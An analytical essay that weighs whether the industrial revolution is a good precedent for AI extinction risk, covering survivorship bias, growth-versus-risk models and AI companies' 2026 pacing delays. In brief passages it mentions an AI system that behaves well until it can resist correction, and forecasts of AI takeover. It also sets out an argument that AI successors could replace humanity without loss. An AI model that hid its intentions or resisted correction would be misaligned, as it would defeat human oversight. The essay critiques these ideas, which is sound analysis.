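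Wood could not have replaced coal for long, but the government could have rewarded people for burning coal more cleanly. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that matching the energy from coal would have required woodland on about a third of England and Wales in 1800, and on one and a half times their area by 1850. Cleaner burning was more practical. In 1785 James Watt patented a furnace that consumed its own smoke, and people could see the advantage without understanding lung disease. Hanlon's estimates suggest that the industrial cities would have grown larger if they had saved even modest amounts of coal.

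More efficient engines might not have reduced total coal use, however. Jevons argued in 1865 that they raise coal consumption by making steam power cheap enough for new uses. A tax on coal would have been a surer way to limit smoke than a prize for better engines, though it would also have raised heating costs for poor families.

Water power was the most practical alternative to steam, since it already drove more of British industry and made no smoke, but it was worse for children. Samuel Greg built Quarry Bank Mill beside a reliable river in a village too small to supply enough workers, so he brought in children from parish workhouses. Because droughts and floods stopped the wheels, the Act of 1833 allowed water mills to make up lost time with up to three extra hours of work a week. A minister who favoured water over steam in 1800 to keep the air cleaner would probably have put more children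 to work, and for longer hours.

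## How far the case applies to technologies that could cause extinction

British towns eventually built sewers and Parliament shortened children's working hours because enough people had survived the damage to demand something better. If a technology killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the harm. People still cite the industrial revolution when discussing such technologies, above all AI. They argue that industrialisation frightened many people and turned out well, so nobody should slow the next transformation either.

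### What one good outcome can show

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate a surgeon's decision to operate on a heart patient. The stated risks were the same in each version, but people rated the decision lower when the patient died. In the same way, Britain's later wealth can make a reckless choice in 1780 look wise.

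A good result is still some evidence that the risk was low. Suppose someone thinks a transformative technology has either a 2 per cent or a 40 per cent chance of ruining a society, and considers the two figures equally likely. Their overall estimate is then 21 per cent. Learning that one such technology did not ruin a society should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50 to 62 per cent, which brings the estimate down to about 16 per cent. One success should therefore reassure a worried person only a little. The calculation also assumes that the old technology and the new one carry the same risk, which is the point in dispute.

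Survivorship bias makes even this small reassurance doubtful. Investors who study only the funds still trading will overestimate returns, because they leave out the funds that failed. With extinction, no one is left to record any of the failures. Imagine 1,000 planets whose peoples all adopt the same dangerous technology. If the risk is 2 per cent, about 980 peoples survive, and if it is 40 per cent, about 600 do. Either way, historians on every surviving planet will find that the technology never wiped out their people. Some philosophers object that we were more likely to survive if the risk was low, so our survival is ordinary evidence that it was, and the question remains open.

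Survivors can partly avoid the problem by counting near misses. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Cases like this are a reason to think the world has avoided nuclear war partly through luck.

Survivorship bias hardly matters for the mills themselves, because no accident with a spinning machine could have killed everyone. It matters much more for the claim that industrialisation as a whole turned out well, because that claim covers the nuclear age, which is not over.

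### Which past events to compare

Anyone who estimates a risk from history has to decide which past events are similar enough to count, which is known as the reference class problem. AI could belong with steam and electricity, or with dangerous weapons. If it surpasses people at everything, it could also belong with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often ended badly for less capable ones.

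The economist Robin Hanson argues in *This Time Is Always Different* that most big changes of the last few centuries were unprecedented in some way, so being unprecedented does not set AI apart. Opponents often blocked such changes in one region for a time, and those regions did badly on average. Hanson would therefore resist a change only if he had concrete reasons to expect it to be unusually bad.

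The German ban on ribbon looms and China's resistance to railways both fit this pattern. But much of the loss came from falling behind Basel and Japan, and a worldwide pause would leave no rival to fall behind. Hanson also gives little weight in his class to technologies that people abandoned for good reasons, such as radioactive dust as a weapon. His point about institutions is stronger. He knows of no committee that got the power to block a change until it looked safe and later allowed it, and he finds the powers that a global pause would need frightening.

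People who agree on the comparison can still draw very different forecasts from it. British income per person grew by about 0.07 per cent a year between 1252 and 1652 and by about 1.02 per cent after 1850, roughly fifteen times as fast. Some forecasters infer that AI could speed growth up another tenfold, to more than 20 per cent a year. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, objects that at the outset of the industrial revolution, growth in a single year was often ten times the long-run average. Such years are much rarer now. An acceleration equally large relative to normal year-to-year variation would bring growth in the richest economies today to only about 2.8 per cent.

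### Correction needs survivors

Muddling through, Wildavsky's resilience and learning by doing all depend on people being able to act on what went wrong. Percival's doctors saw what long hours did to children in one mill, and legislators could use that knowledge to protect children in other mills. No one would be left to do this after extinction, so we can't infer from Britain's correction of its mills, gas works and sewers whether trial and error would work for a technology whose first major failure killed everyone.

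Correction also takes time. When Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026, he compared AI with industrialisation, calling it "a transformation of similar magnitude, with perhaps even greater consequences" (Vatican, 2026). He was following Leo XIII, who defended the rights of industrial workers in his encyclical *Rerum Novarum* in 1891, 122 years after Arkwright patented the water frame. Even the fastest British correction described in the previous section, the control of acid gas from alkali works, took 25 years. Some forecasters expect AI to take only about 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything.

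This difference applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. A dangerous technology can fail in small ways first, and people can learn from those failures, as Trevithick did when he added a second safety valve after the Greenwich explosion. The worrying cases are a technology that works well at a small scale and fails only at a large one, and an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction.

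The objection that people can wait and repair the damage afterwards fails when the damage could be extinction, but this does not show that delay would help. Someone who favours delay must still show that the extra time would lower the risk and that somebody could enforce the delay. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) calls slowing AI the right decision but concedes that it will be hard, practically and politically.

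### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the comparison with past technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their joint work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades and recommends policies to improve resilience and promote diffusion. They expect slow change because a new capability affects the economy only after companies have built products, reorganised work and dealt with regulators. Steam is a good precedent, since it added most to British productivity about a century after Watt's patent. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) also expects AI's full economic effect to take time and to depend on policy.

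Narayanan and Kapoor also use the industrial revolution to show the limits of foresight. At its start, they write, people could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, takes them to mean that laws against the catastrophic harms of very advanced AI would be premature, because lawmakers would target the wrong things. That follows only if people will have long warning of those harms. The people of 1780 lost nothing by failing to prepare for computers, which were more than 150 years away.

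Slow adoption also does not protect against deliberate misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A criminal does not have to wait for companies to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that societies should become better at withstanding attacks. When worms began to spread through the internet, defenders paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and repaired software faster, rather than restricting access to computers. Against engineered viruses, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

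Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI out of circulation. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no equally scarce ingredient, and rivals can match the best systems within months. Their argument is more convincing for copying an existing model than for building the next one, which takes enormous numbers of specialised chips that inspectors can find.

Resilience works best against harms that people can recover from. A hospital can restore its computers after an attack, but nobody can recover from extinction, so resilience measures would have to prevent it entirely. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the American government has been poor at resilience policy, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Victorian towns had similar trouble paying for sewers.

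Other critics dispute the comparison itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains. If machines replace brain power too, it is unclear what work would remain for people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

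Even if AI is a normal technology, the history of such technologies offers little comfort to the people who live through the change. Many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers before them, and their health stayed poor for thousands of years. Some changes, including vaccination and clean water, did help people almost at once. Technologies that strengthen production or armies seem more likely to benefit the powerful first. In Britain, average pay bought slightly more in 1840 than in 1780, so the evidence doesn't show that most workers lost, but the handloom weavers never shared in the wealth that followed. Two or three revolutions are also a very small sample for forecasting another.

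### Whether extinction would be a new kind of loss

Some people accept that AI could end the human species but deny that this makes it unique. When farmers killed or absorbed a tribe of hunter-gatherers, the tribe lost its whole world, but history continued without it. These people argue that the end of humanity likewise need not be the end of everything valuable, because AI systems could go on to have friendships, adventures and discoveries of their own.

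Hanson similarly regards AI systems as humanity's descendants, since they learn from human writing and take on human values. He thinks people should expect these descendants to disagree with them and win the conflicts that follow, as children eventually do. He does not expect AI systems to kill their ancestors, though he grants they might.

The strength of this argument depends on whether AI systems can have experiences that matter, which nobody knows. If they can't, a world of machines after human extinction would have no value, however productive it was. Even if they can, the people they killed would still have lost everything. Hunter-gatherers likewise had no reason to welcome being massacred by people whose descendants would build cities.

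### Weighing growth against extinction

In a 2024 paper, Charles Jones derives a rule for when to stop using AI. Let g be the extra growth that AI brings each year, δ the yearly chance that it kills everyone, and v the value of a year of life as a multiple of a person's annual spending. Another year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δv, so people should continue only while v is less than g/δ. If AI adds 10 per cent to growth each year and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, they should stop when v reaches 10.

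Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because extra spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, v rises by 0.1 a year and takes 40 years to reach 10. If welfare has a ceiling, of the kind Jones uses, v + 1 grows in proportion to income and takes only about four and a half years to rise from 7 to 11. This difference in speed is why such similar assumptions led to risks of one in three and about 4 per cent in the example that Clancy borrowed from Jones.

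Jones also finds that even cautious people should accept a much larger risk if AI would make them live longer, because they would then be weighing a risk to life against longer life. But his calculation assumes that the risk, δ, stays the same however long people wait. People can therefore use his rule to decide when to stop using a dangerous technology, but not to work out whether a delay would make it safer.

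In Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, faster progress can lower the total risk, mainly because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a dangerous period lasts 40 years and carries a 0.5 per cent risk each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the period to 20 years and lowers the total risk to about 10 per cent.

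This argument works only for risks that build up with time, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war. If the danger comes from each new invention, going through the same inventions twice as fast carries the same 18 per cent risk. Gan (2026) argues in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the result also requires standing still to be dangerous. Britain in 1780 faced almost no risk of extinction from staying as it was, so this argument gave it no reason to hurry. It has more force for a world that already has nuclear weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also treat technology as a single quantity that can only grow faster or slower, which leaves out the option of speeding up safety alone.

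### What a delay could buy

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how the value of delay depends on the productivity of safety research. The model has one AI company, which divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger AI and research into safety. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot overtake the company. At full speed the company would get through the dangerous period in 18 months, so with the maximum delay it would take 30.

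By the end of that period, the risk without extra protection is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it nearly six times. If all computing power goes to safety and the research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them together take about 17. If the research were half as productive, they would take about 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises.

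In one of Gan's policies, the company first puts everything into safety and then does the development it would otherwise have done from the start. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so a company that starts a year late can keep to its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use much of the rest for more safety work. If safety research is only just productive enough for this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.

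The 75 per cent is an assumption, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model produces the 8 per cent from that assumption and others, so neither figure is an estimate of the real danger. The companion paper shows how much the results depend on the assumed starting risk. Gan calculates that the paper's plan, which takes computing power from customers without delaying any AI advance, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 per cent. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the plan lowers it to 14 per cent.

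Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's 2026 calculations depend on a similar figure, and a regulator setting Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap would need one too. In Gan's model, slowing down can even increase the danger, because each extra month with a powerful AI system in use adds risk. A delay in that model helps only if the safety work done in that time lowers the risk by more than the delay raises it.

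### The six-week delay at Anthropic

AI companies began to slow some of their own work in 2026. The AI Futures Project calls this "pacing the frontier", which it defines in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AI above a certain level of capability is developed. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei explained, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

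The AI Futures Project estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while one training run waits. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic might have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

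| Measure | Modelled delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Modelled delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that a law start with 60 to 90 days.

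Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He thinks developers can make the risks very small if they slow down enough and make the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would want the US to resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

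Voluntary delays also depend on competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has presented three pacing proposals to his staff, but according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, it will probably be difficult to get every leading developer to agree on one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier slowdowns were a good first step, but that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and had to use the extra time to put serious safeguards in place. In November the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months.
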